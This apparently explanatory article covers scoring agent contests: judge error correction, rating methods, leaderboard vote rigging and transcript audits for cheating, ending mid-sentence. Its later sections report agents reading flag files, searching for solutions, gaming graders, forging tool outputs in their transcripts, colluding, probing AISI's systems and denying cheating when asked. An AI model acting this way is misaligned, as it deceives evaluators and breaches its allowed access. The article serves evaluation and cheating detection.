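High overall agreement with human experts can hide weak agreement on individual criteria. Zhou and colleagues used a model to compare pairs of AI-written evaluators, and it picked the same overall winner as human experts in 97.5% of cases. It agreed with them 75% of the time on the individual criteria, and only 50% of the time on the quality of the plan.

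Solving the equation for θ recovers the true rates:

θ = (p + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

The formula comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to model judges. For A it gives 0.51/0.85 = 60%, and for B 0.30/0.60 = 50%. But it works only with each agent's own error rates:

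| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 50% |
| Observed pass rate | 56% | 60% |
| Corrected with each agent's own error rates | 60% | 50% |
| Corrected with the average of the two agents' rates | 53% | 59% |
| Corrected with A's rates only | 60% | 65% |

Using average rates leaves the order wrong and widens B's false lead from 4 points to 5.5. The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that ignores the quality of the work. When the index is small, dividing by it enlarges any remaining error.

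### The uncertainty that labels add

In practice, the organiser has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a sample of labelled work. If the evaluator judges n tasks and people label m₁ correct and m₀ wrong outputs, the standard error of the corrected rate is roughly the square root of

[p(1 − p)/n + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀]/(Se + Sp − 1)²

With 400 judged tasks and 50 labels of each kind for each agent, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points for A and 7.6 for B. The standard error of the difference between them is 8.8 points, so sampling error could easily hide the true gap of 10 points.

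Resampling is another way to account for uncertainty in an evaluator's measured accuracy. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a classifier got 61 of 70 positive cases and 91 of 94 negative ones right. The researchers drew new values for both accuracy rates 10,000 times, along with new samples of the papers under study, and corrected for the classifier's errors each time. The spread of the results gave the margin of error. This margin doesn't account for the possibility that the rates differ on a new kind of case, which the researchers say they did not test.

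Surprisingly, it can be better to ignore the evaluator than to correct it. If people simply labelled 100 randomly chosen outputs from each agent and compared the success rates, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points instead of 8.8. A method called prediction-powered inference combines the two sources:

estimate = success rate in the labelled sample + λ × (pass rate on all tasks − pass rate in the labelled sample)

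When the evaluator is poor, λ is small and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. In the example, the best λ reduces the standard error to about 5.3 points. The labelled outputs must be a random sample of each agent's own work, so every new entrant needs its own labels.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a Mistral Large judge reversed the ranking of two models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B answered 76.6% correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B 71.8%, but the judge scored them at 69.9% and 82.6%. It had rejected about a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and almost none of Qwen's. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers widened the false gap, putting Gemma 33 points behind. Prediction-powered inference ranked the models correctly but estimated the gap at about 15 points, when it was about 5.

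The judge in that test saw each model's reasoning without its final answer. On Gemma's work it was close to useless, with a Youden's index of 0.09, which is too low for any formula to help much. Fiedler advises reporting sensitivity, specificity and Youden's index for each model, and making weaker claims when these values are poor or clearly differ between models.

### Error rates that move with the agent

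The same problem occurs with successive versions of coding agents. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three model judges assess fixes by 35 agents on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and compared the verdicts with the test results. The judges were more likely to approve a fix that had failed the tests if it came from a stronger agent, even after Li adjusted for differences between tasks. A stronger agent's failed fixes probably look more like correct ones. Li found the same pattern across eight versions of another agent on the same tasks.

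When Li corrected a new version's score with error rates measured on the previous version, the comparison's average error rose from 3.8 points to 19.5. A judge's errors can differ between two agents for mundane reasons. In a test on tau-bench, one judge reversed a nine-point gap because it penalized a procedural habit that the benchmark's scoring ignored. Earlier audits of SWE-bench Verified showed that the test results are an imperfect standard, so some apparent judge errors may be test errors.

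An anchor set that never changes can show whether the evaluator has changed, but not whether it judges new agents' work correctly, because the set contains none of that work. Some of the cases therefore have to come from the current entrants. The organiser still needs the fixed cases for replacing the evaluator itself.

A judge can treat agents differently even when their identities are hidden. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of web agents in which three older judges recognised 84–88% of successes among the shortest runs but only 18–48% among the longest. With these judges, an agent that works slowly and carefully would lose credit for correct work. The long runs may also have differed in other ways, so length may not be the cause.

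Comparing error rates by run length, type of task and number of tool calls soon leaves too few labels in each group. Ameur and colleagues divided runs into 48 such groups. With 600 labels, only 21% of the runs they wanted to score fell in groups with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. That share rose to 80% with 4,800 labels.

An organiser can avoid having to cover every group by auditing the entrants' runs at random, with a known chance that a person checks each run. The organiser starts with a predicted result for every run and corrects the predictions for the checked runs, dividing each correction by the chance of a check. If that chance is 12%, one checked run stands for about eight. In a simulation with the 48 groups, a 12% audit kept the average error at about 2 points. In another simulation, with four agents, applying the same correction to all of them never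 recovered the right order in 250 attempts. The researchers built the simulated judge to have uneven errors, so this shows what can go wrong but doesn't measure how often.

### The judge's share of the result

Some contests have no single correct answer to check the judge against, but an organiser can still measure how much the result depends on the judge. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) did this with 378 actions from a wargame refereed by AI. Each player stated the odds that an action would work, the judge set a difficulty, and a die roll decided the outcome. Epstein kept the actions and rolls fixed and changed only the judge or its instructions.

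Repeating the judging with the same model changed 3–6% of outcomes when the judge could only adjust a difficulty set by the rules, and 14–16% when it chose the difficulty itself. Switching to another company's model changed about 3 percentage points more than that, although Epstein warns that nine games are too few to be sure. Without the repeat runs, readers could easily have blamed the switch for changes that came mostly from the original model's inconsistency.

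Epstein then divided the variation in the odds of success among its possible sources. The action itself accounted for 34.0%, the choice of judge for 1.0% and the method of judging for 0.2%. Particular combinations of judge and method accounted for 5.6%, and 59.2% was unexplained.

The 1% figure means only that the two judges were about equally generous on average. A panel of four judges changed 40 of the 378 outcomes that the rules alone would have produced, but successes rose by only 8, because 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures. In a contest, an entrant that gained most of the 24 successes could overtake one that lost most of the 16, even though the overall pass rate would barely change.

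One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and its count changed every time Epstein reran a judge. Another rested on 190 rulings, and its count changed in only one rerun. An organiser can likewise count how many judged items separate first place from second. Epstein also proposes publishing, with every judged result, a short statement of the method, the exact judge and its settings, how often the judge's rulings change between runs, and the judge's share of the score. In the sorting contest, that share is at most seven points, so the judge can reorder only entrants whose speed scores are within seven points of each other.

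## Turning results into a ranking

Even if the evaluator judges every task and match correctly, the organiser can pick the wrong winner by combining the results badly. The risk is greatest in head-to-head contests, where an agent's record depends on its opponents as well as its own ability.

### Win rates, Elo and the Bradley-Terry model

The simplest measure is the average win rate, which is an agent's wins plus half its draws, divided by its matches. It works well in a round robin, where each agent plays every other agent equally often. When schedules differ, an agent can get a high win rate by meeting weak opponents.

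Elo ratings allow for the strength of the opposition. If agents i and j have ratings rᵢ and rⱼ, the predicted chance that i wins is

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. After each match, the organiser updates both ratings:

new rᵢ = old rᵢ + K × (result − P(i beats j))

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K is often 16 or 32. An agent that wins half its matches against opponents rated 1,400 will settle near 1,400. One that wins three-quarters of its matches against opponents rated 1,100 will settle near 1,290, a lower rating despite its higher win rate.

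Updating after every match makes the latest results count most. In a 100-game poker test for *CATArena*, Elo ratings kept swinging while win rates settled down. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this problem. It uses the same formula for P, but it fits all the ratings at once by maximising

Σ log P(winner beats loser)

over all the matches, so their order doesn't matter. According to *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Chatbot Arena switched from Elo to Bradley-Terry for better statistical estimates. *CodeClash* also fits its ratings to all the results at once, though it calls them Elo. In a complete round robin, Bradley-Terry puts the agents in the same order as their win rates, so it changes the ranking only when schedules are unequal.

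Both methods assume that one fixed number describes each agent's strength. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 4 to 1. Real results can break this rule. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two versions of AlphaGo and another Go program, Zen. The first version of AlphaGo beat the second 70% of the time, the second always beat Zen, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

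The formula is also less accurate for closely related models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry predicts. It attributes this to people comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard order. The correction matters more when comparing a new version with the old one, or a program with its parent in an evolutionary search.

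### Tournaments between agents that revise their code

A *CodeClash* tournament lasts 15 rounds. In each round, two agents have up to 30 steps to edit their programs, the programs play each other, and both agents receive the logs but can't see each other's code. The agent that wins more rounds wins the tournament. Eight models played ten tournaments against every rival in each of six games, so the schedule was balanced. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with a rating of 1,389, ahead of GPT-5 with 1,360. That gap gives it a 54% chance of beating GPT-5 under the formula.

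Counting tournaments instead of rounds makes sense because the rounds aren't independent. Sonnet won 71% of its rounds overall but fewer than a third of the rounds that followed a loss. Treating 15 rounds as 15 independent results would make the margins of error too small.

*CATArena* shares much more, giving agents the logs, the leaderboard and one another's code after each round. They play Gomoku (five in a row), Texas hold'em, chess and bridge over four rounds, and two further tasks measure how fast their code runs. Sharing code can change the results. When *CodeClash* let three models read each other's earlier programs in one game, GPT-5's share of rounds won rose by 7.8 percentage points to 74.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 5.5 points to 22.7%, though the order of the three stayed the same.

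In its games, *CATArena* measures initial strength by the average win rate of an agent's first program against the other agents' first programs. To measure improvement, it gives each program a global score, which is its average win rate against every other program from every agent and every round. The rate of improvement is the slope of a straight line through an agent's four global scores, so +0.030 means a gain of 3 percentage points per round. Six models in the same simple harness got these results:

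| Model | Gomoku, initial | Gomoku, change per round | Hold'em, initial | Hold'em, change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.88 | +0.030 | 0.58 | +0.072 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 0.23 | +0.014 | 0.01 | +0.006 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 0.33 | −0.046 | 0.04 | −0.011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.25 | +0.156 | 0.01 | +0.024 |
| GPT-5 | 0.48 | +0.012 | 0.16 | +0.025 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.85 | −0.196 | 0.20 | +0.019 |

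Putting every past version in the opponent pool (the agents an entrant plays against) makes the rate of improvement more meaningful, because all of an agent's programs face nearly the same opponents. If programs played only others from the same round, an agent that improved as fast as its rivals would seem not to improve at all. Including past versions doesn't affect initial strength, which is measured using only first-round programs.

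But the pool also contains the agent's own programs. With six agents and four rounds, each program has 23 opponents, three of them by the same agent. If an agent's later programs always beat its earlier ones but did no better against other agents' programs, its global score would still rise by 1/23, or 0.043, per round, which is more than Claude gained at Gomoku. The organiser can avoid this by leaving out matches between an agent's own programs.

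An agent that keeps submitting nearly the same program can also inflate its rivals' scores, because a rival that beats the program gets credit for the win four times. Broken programs also give opponents wins they didn't earn. DeepSeek's first chess program produced only errors, and the rules counted an error as a forfeit.

The Gomoku figures are weak evidence about which model is better, because the researchers ran the full experiment only once. They repeated the first two rounds four times, and in the first round of Gomoku the ranks of four of the six models had standard deviations of 1.5 to 1.9 places, about what random ranks would give. The researchers nevertheless describe the rankings as stable.

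### A copy that changes the ranking

Suppose three sorting programs, A, B and C, race head to head. A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, so each has an average win rate of 50%. Then somebody enters an exact copy of C, which draws with C.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against the copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| B | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 67% |
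| C | 1 | 0 | – | 0.5 | 50% |
| Copy of C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | – | 50% |

B now leads and A is last, although no program has changed. Bradley-Terry gives the same order.

Because of this, an evolutionary search that chooses parents by Elo, as RoboPhD does, could keep replacing one program with another without any of them getting better. The search would first copy B because B leads. After three more copies of B, A would lead with 67% against B's 58%, and the search would start copying A.

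### Nash averaging and voting methods

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to deal with copies of agents. In this method, two imaginary players each choose a mix of agents, and an agent drawn from one mix plays an agent drawn from the other. Nash averaging finds a mix that no other mix can beat on average, and takes the most even one if there are several. An agent's score is its average result against that mix.

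With the original three programs, the mix gives each a weight of 1/3. When the copy arrives, A and B keep 1/3 each, while C and its copy get 1/6 each. Counting a match against oneself as a draw, the scores are:

- **A:** 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/6 × 0 = 50%
- **B:** 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 1 = 50%
- **C and its copy:** 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 50%

Balduzzi and colleagues work with the logarithm of the odds instead of win rates, but in this example the programs tie either way.

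The method has serious drawbacks for a contest. If one agent beats each of the others more often than not, it gets all the weight, and everyone's score depends only on how they did against it. Small changes in results can also cause large changes in scores. In one of the researchers' examples, A beats B, B beats C and C narrowly beats A, so all three tie. If A improves just enough to beat C, A gets all the weight, and B's score falls from the equivalent of a 50% chance of winning to about 18%. Random error in a few matches could therefore decide the ranking.

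Nash averaging can also weight tasks, by seeking the mix that is hardest for agents. When applied to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, it rated human performance equal to that of the best agents. Balduzzi and colleagues take this as a sign that the collection favours games that agents play well. But *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) argues that such a method may judge agents on just a few tasks and gives the organiser no way to make important tasks count for more.

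Alternatives from voting theory treat each task or judge as a voter who ranks the agents. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that Nash averaging is a rediscovery of an existing voting method, maximal lotteries, extended to other kinds of score. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) develops a version in which adding a copy of a model leaves the other models' weights unchanged, provided the copy is no better than the original.

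Maximal lotteries give each agent a weight, whereas Ranked Pairs gives an ordinary ranking. It goes through the pairwise results from the most decisive to the least, and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. For the three Go programs, it first accepts that the second AlphaGo version beats Zen (100%), then that the first version beats the second (70%). It rejects Zen's win over the first version (60%) because that would complete a cycle. The final ranking is the first AlphaGo version, the second version, then Zen.

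*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that copies don't change the winner under Ranked Pairs in ordinary voting. But when the researchers added eight near-copies to a simulation of eight agents, ranking errors generally rose across the methods they tested. Those methods had to learn the ranking from a sample of results, so a guarantee that assumes complete results may not hold in a real contest. Most organisers would do better to limit each team to one entry, remove obvious copies and publish the full table of pairwise results so anyone can check it for cycles.

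### Schedules, first moves and weights

The number of pairs in a round robin grows quickly, from 28 with eight agents to 4,950 with 100. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested formats that need fewer comparisons to rank groups of eight attempts by an agent, and used the rankings to train the agent. Training with a full round robin gave an average win rate of 32.9% on travel-planning tasks. A knockout that used a preliminary ranking to keep the best attempts apart in the early rounds gave 32.5% with half the comparisons. A double-elimination format with a random draw needed as many comparisons as the knockout but gave only 30.2%, probably because good attempts met too soon.

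That evidence is indirect because it measures the trained agent, not the accuracy of the rankings. A seeded knockout looks good enough for a search that ranks thousands of candidates. It is harder to defend for a published ranking, because an entrant that loses its first match through bad luck gets no chance to recover.

Unequal numbers of matches can also distort Bradley-Terry ratings when the results don't fit the rating model. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found that including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model with the most matches in their Chatbot Arena data, moved six other models up by one to three places relative to one another.

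First-move advantage is easier to remove. If the first player wins 60% of games between equally strong agents, one that always moves first will look much better than one that never does. *CATArena* swaps colours after each Gomoku or chess game, has both sides play the same bridge hands, and shuffles the poker seats. It plays only eight Gomoku games per pair, so the win rate between two equally strong agents has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, though averages over many opponents are much more reliable.

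The weights for combining games or tasks can change who wins. Sonnet 4.5 came first overall in *CodeClash* but fourth at poker. Its simple average rating across the six games is 32 points higher than GPT-5's. Without Core War, where Sonnet 4.5's rating was 1,641 and GPT-5's was 1,199, GPT-5 would lead by 50 points. An organiser should fix the weights before the contest and report whether leaving out any one game changes the winner.

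### When a lead should count as a tie

A table that lists agents from first to last implies that every gap is real. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) describes how to give each agent a range of possible ranks instead:

1. Test every pair of agents for a difference, using their results on the same tasks.
2. Make the tests stricter to allow for the number of pairs, since some gaps will look real by chance.
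3. Count how many agents are clearly better than a given agent and how many are clearly worse.

If two of the other nine agents in a contest are clearly better than agent P and five are clearly worse, P's rank could be anywhere from third to fifth. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the same idea and treats the order of two models as unresolved if the confidence interval for their difference includes zero. Organisers can show such pairs as ties. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, reports which models it can't statistically separate from the top one.

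Checking whether two agents' confidence intervals overlap is only a rough guide to whether their scores differ. Suppose two agents score 60% and 66%, each with a standard error of 2 points. Their 95% intervals overlap, but the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, so a 6-point gap is just large enough to be statistically significant in a single comparison. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a simple correction for that many comparisons raises the required gap to about 9 points, so these two agents should be tied in the ranking. Testing both agents on the same tasks usually reduces the standard error of the difference, because hard tasks tend to lower both scores.

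If there is only one prize, tied agents can share it or play more matches under a rule that the organiser announced beforehand. Separating close rivals takes many matches. For example, a 55% win rate is clearly above 50% only after nearly 400 matches.

### How few votes can change the winner

Rankings that ignore ties can depend on very little evidence. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that deleting 2 of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes made the top two models swap places. In those votes, one of the top two had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprising losses like these affect ratings most. Under the Elo formula with K = 32, a favourite with a 95% chance of winning gains less than 2 points for a win and loses about 30 for a defeat.

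The researchers chose those two votes with hindsight, so the result shows that the top two were almost level, not that any two lost votes would change the leader. Rankings outside language models can be fragile too. Deleting 17 of 109,892 NBA basketball games was enough to change the top team. MT-bench, which used 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators, was much sturdier. Changing its leader required deleting 92 of 3,355 human verdicts.

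*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that reversing three Chatbot Arena votes was also enough for one model to overtake another, while random changes barely moved the overall order. When the overtaking model's confidence interval had to lie entirely above the other's, the reversal took about 13 times as many changes on average. Some rankings could still be reversed under this stricter test, but treating close results as ties would prevent many of the easiest reversals.

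### Vote manipulation and defences

Someone who wants to rig a public vote can't pick which past votes to delete. On Chatbot Arena, the attacker also has to recognise the unnamed models from their answers. Fleisig and colleagues could identify downloadable models with over 80% precision, and did better than chance with others. They tested three kinds of manipulation on about 100,000 past votes:

- **Strategic voting:** the attacker votes for the target model when it appears and for the weaker model when it doesn't. With up to 10,000 extra votes, this simple rule moved models up by as many as 15 places, and a slower method managed 20.
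- **Strategic prompting:** the attacker asks questions that suit the target and votes honestly. One model rose from 33rd to 18th through questions in Hungarian.
- **Strategic nomination:** the attacker enters copies of another model that the target beats but its rivals find harder. Ten copies lifted one model from 19th to 4th, though most gains were between one and seven places.

Combining the last two moved one model up 45 places. The amount of manipulation needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of genuine votes.

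Other estimates vary widely. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found in a simulation that about a thousand votes could change an undefended leaderboard. In *InterPol* (2026), moving a model from fifth to first took 45,800 interactions with the site, or 22,200 if the attacker also voted down higher-ranked rivals. These totals include interactions in which the attacker doesn't vote, and reaching first place is harder than gaining a place or two lower down.

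The developers of Chatbot Arena worked with the researchers behind the thousand-vote estimate on defences, including logins and tests to keep out bots. Fleisig and colleagues also suggest looking for voters whose choices always help the same model, and stopping people from viewing many pairs without voting. Neither measure would catch strategic prompting, since those votes are honest. Grouping similar prompts and giving each group a fixed weight should help more against it.

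One defence tested against added copies is a version of Bradley-Terry that gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models. It cut the most places a developer could gain by adding copies from 15 to 8, but the average possible gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes that developers rank their own models and that the site use those rankings to correct its estimates. A developer then has little to gain from entering many variants in the hope that one gets lucky, as some developers did with private variants on Chatbot Arena. The method worked in simulations, even when developers made some mistakes in their rankings.

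Most contests between agents have no public vote, so the first kind of attack isn't possible. The other two remain possible wherever entrants can submit several agents or help choose the tasks.

### Reasons to harm rivals and help friends

If the prize depends only on rank, an entrant gains when a rival does worse. Suppose a game lets a player make an opponent lose 100 points without gaining any itself or being caught. A player who cares only about its own points has no reason to do this, but one who wants to finish first might even give up a few of its own points for the chance. Caspar Oesterheld makes this argument in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* and adds that prizes for only the top few places also encourage risky play. An agent with a 10% chance of first place and a 90% chance of last may win more prizes than one that reliably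 finishes tenth.

Paying each entrant in proportion to its points would solve the problem in principle, but then anyone could earn money just by entering. Oesterheld suggests splitting the entrants into two groups at random. Agents in group A play only agents in group B, and the organiser ranks each group separately. Since no agent plays a rival for the same prize, lowering an opponent's score no longer improves an agent's own rank.

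With 40 entrants, each agent would meet 20 opponents instead of 39, which increases the error from the choice of opponents by about 40%. Observers may also combine the two rankings and declare an overall winner, which would restore the old incentive. Publishing only ranks makes this harder, but it hides how close the results were. The split is therefore most useful in games where players can hurt each other at little loss to themselves. In chess or Gomoku, the only way to harm an opponent within the rules is to beat it, which is what the contest is meant to reward.

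Prizes based on rank also encourage collusion when a team controls several entries. In 2004, a team from the University of Southampton entered 60 programs in a prisoner's dilemma tournament. The programs recognised one another by their opening moves, and some then sacrificed their own scores to help others. The team took the top three places. In a contest with 20 agents, a program that wins 55% of its matches against outsiders would reach about 64% if four helpers always lost to it, enough to finish ahead of an honest rival that wins 60%.

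Agents may also work together without their developers arranging it, as the agents on the ExploitGym message board did. The organiser can limit each team to one entry and look for matches in which an agent plays far below its usual standard. If teams must have several entries, the organiser can also use the two-group format and put all of a team's entries in the same group. They then never play each other, so none of them can lose on purpose to help another.

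## Reviewing runs for cheating and deciding what follows

Losing matches on purpose may show up in the results, but many other kinds of cheating don't. Two entrants in the sorting contest might submit equally fast programs, one written from scratch and the other copied from a solution found online. The difference appears only in their transcripts, the records of each agent's reasoning, tool calls and outputs. An organiser who reads the transcripts after scoring can still catch an exploit before announcing a winner.

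### Records that an agent can't edit

A transcript is good evidence only if the agent had no way to change it. The organiser's software should record each request to the model and each tool call as it happens, and store the record on a machine that no entrant can access. Entrants can still bring their own harness if its calls go through this software.

The organiser can chain the log entries to show that nobody altered them later. Entry i gets the fingerprint hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ), where H is a cryptographic hash function, so changing an entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. If the organiser publishes the last fingerprint when the contest closes, even the organiser can't edit the log after that without being detected.

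A chained log can prove that an agent reported passing all its tests, but not that the report was true. Agents in the ExploitGym incident put false tool outputs in their own transcripts, so reviewers also need records from outside the agent's account. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tracks code changes and file access during each run. Network logs help too. In one cybersecurity test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

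### From automatic search to a verdict

Few organisers have time to read every transcript in full. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 puzzles from Cybench, a hacking benchmark in which agents must find a hidden flag. The researchers, from the security company Dreadnode, gave each model every puzzle under three sets of instructions. The 1,518 runs contained about 168,000 messages, and the audit had four stages:

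1. **Model judge:** Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each transcript and labelled any cheating.
2. **Pattern search:** a program looked for signs such as a web search that named the puzzle's original contest, or a command to read a flag file.
3. **Second look:** the judge reconsidered the cases where the pattern search had found something it had missed.
4. **Human review:** a person settled the remaining disagreements, checked flagged actions and spot-checked verdicts of medium confidence.

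So no one read all 1,518 transcripts in full. The researchers added the pattern search because the judge missed cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111. Cheating that both the judge and the pattern search missed probably never reached the human reviewer.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with a reviewer that flags too much, for example every internet search, and then using human verdicts to narrow its criteria. CAISI's reviewing models made fewer mistakes when they were given the intended solution and whether the agent had succeeded. Examples of what not to flag also helped. CAISI combines the verdicts of several models and has them cite the numbers of the relevant messages, so that a person can go straight to the evidence.

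Reviewers need a written rule, or two of them may reach opposite verdicts on the same action. Kouremetis and colleagues allowed searches for a general technique, such as "RSA padding oracle attack", but not for a write-up of the puzzle itself. CAISI's instructions for CVE-Bench originally banned looking up any further information about the vulnerability, but reviewers thought it reasonable to download the software's source code. CAISI rewrote the rule to allow that while still banning published analyses of the vulnerability. The automatic review also flagged fewer honest runs under the clearer rules.

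### Why a flag needs confirming

Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs involve cheating. A detector flags 90% of cheating runs (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of honest runs (its specificity). It therefore flags 18 of the 20 cheating runs and 49 of the 980 honest ones. Only 27% of the flags are correct, and an organiser who punished every flagged run would punish nearly three honest runs for each cheating one. Reading the 67 flagged transcripts solves most of this problem with about a fifteenth of the work of reading all 1,000.

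As with false passes, the problem arises because cheating is rare. If a third of the runs involved cheating, about 90% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

Confirming the flagged runs doesn't recover the two cheats that the detector missed. A random check of 100 of the 933 unflagged runs would have about a 20% chance of finding at least one of them. Testing the detector on transcripts with known cheating gives a better estimate of how much it misses, and AISI did this with its own monitor.

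False accusations also bias an evaluator if they affect some entrants more than others. Say two agents never cheat and both pass 60% of their tasks, but the detector wrongly flags 2% of one agent's runs and 8% of the other's. If flagged runs score zero, the agents get 58.8% and 55.2%. A detector can wrongly flag one agent more often when that agent uses unusual but honest methods. Dreadnode's pattern search, for instance, flagged some commands to read a flag file that were part of a legitimate attack on the target server.

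It is also unfair if reviewers miss cheating more often in some entrants' runs than in others. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote down any reasoning for the specific action that counted as cheating, so a reviewer who relied on written reasoning would catch its cheating less often than that of an agent that explained every step. Organisers should compare the rates of false flags and missed cheating between entrants, and the people who confirm flags shouldn't know whose run they are reading.

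### Tests of cheating detectors

*EvilGenie* compared three ways of catching agents that cheat on programming problems with human review: held-back tests, model judges, and a check for edits to the test files. For each problem, the researchers held back a random 30% of the tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. The model judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases, but the held-back tests added very little. One likely reason is that an honest program with a bug can also fail those tests, so a failure doesn't prove cheating.

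These results support using a model judge to search transcripts, but they provide less evidence about its judgment in borderline cases, which are the ones entrants will dispute. The Dreadnode study also included no independent test of its judge's accuracy in that setting. The judge was an Anthropic model judging six Anthropic models, including itself. It can't have been very lenient, though, because Anthropic's models had the highest rate of attempted cheating when the instructions contained no rule against it.

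Reviewers can't rely on asking an agent whether it cheated. In AISI's tests, models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading the models' reasoning wasn't enough either, because they often cheated without mentioning it there. Some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

### Why measured rates differ so much

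Published rates of cheating range from 0.1% to 37.1%, partly because they measure different things. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old logs for successes due to cheating.

| Audit | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, SWE-bench Verified | Successes due to solution contamination, among all runs | At least 0.1% |
| CAISI, SWE-bench Verified | Successes due to grader gaming, among all runs | At least 0.2% |
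| CAISI, Cybench | Successes due to solution contamination, among all runs | At least 0.3% |
| CAISI, CVE-Bench | Successes due to grader gaming, among all runs | At least 4.8% |
| Dreadnode, Cybench | Runs with any attempt to cheat | 33.0% |
| Dreadnode, Cybench | Successes with signs of cheating, among all successes | 37.1% |

The Dreadnode rates are for runs without any rule against cheating. Agents passed 210 of those 506 runs, and 78 of the passes showed signs of cheating. Those 78 passes are 15.4% of all runs, the fairest figure to compare with CAISI's 0.3% for the same benchmark, and still about fifty times as high.

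Easier web access probably explains much of the difference. Dreadnode gave its agents dedicated tools for web search and reading pages, and 161 of the 167 runs with attempted cheating involved web search. CAISI's agents had to reach the internet through their coding tools. The audits also counted cheating differently. CAISI counted a success only if cheating had produced it, whereas Kouremetis and colleagues counted any success with signs of cheating, even if a search for the answer had found nothing useful.

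Dreadnode tested newer models, but neither Dreadnode nor AISI found a clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheats. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' standard warnings may already suppress cheating. Such warnings can't explain much of the gap with CAISI, which acknowledges that its old Cybench instructions didn't forbid models from looking up flags.

A model's cheating rate can change with the choice of tasks. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a METR report that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. In Dreadnode's runs without a rule, the same model tried to cheat on 30% of puzzles. Rates also vary between models on the same tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. A cheating rate therefore applies only to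 a particular model in a particular test, and an organiser can't borrow one from another benchmark.

The Dreadnode study also introduces the solve rate, which counts only passes without signs of cheating. This rate was 26.1%, compared with an ordinary pass rate of 41.5%. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap to cheating, but this probably overstates how much cheating inflated the models' apparent ability. With strict instructions not to cheat, the solve rate rose to 34.4%, so the models could have solved some of the puzzles honestly, and the inflation was probably closer to 7 points.

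### What prohibitions achieved and whether they backfired

In its milder prohibition, Dreadnode told agents to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the solution or read the flag from the test's own files. In the stricter one, it listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Attempted cheating fell from 33.0% of runs to 18.6% with the milder wording and 8.5% with the stricter wording. Passes with signs of cheating fell from 78 to 30 and 11, respectively. Organisers can add such an instruction with almost no effort.

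AISI's tests, which also have rules, provide a rough comparison for three of the same models. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs each. These are the percentages of runs with attempted cheating:

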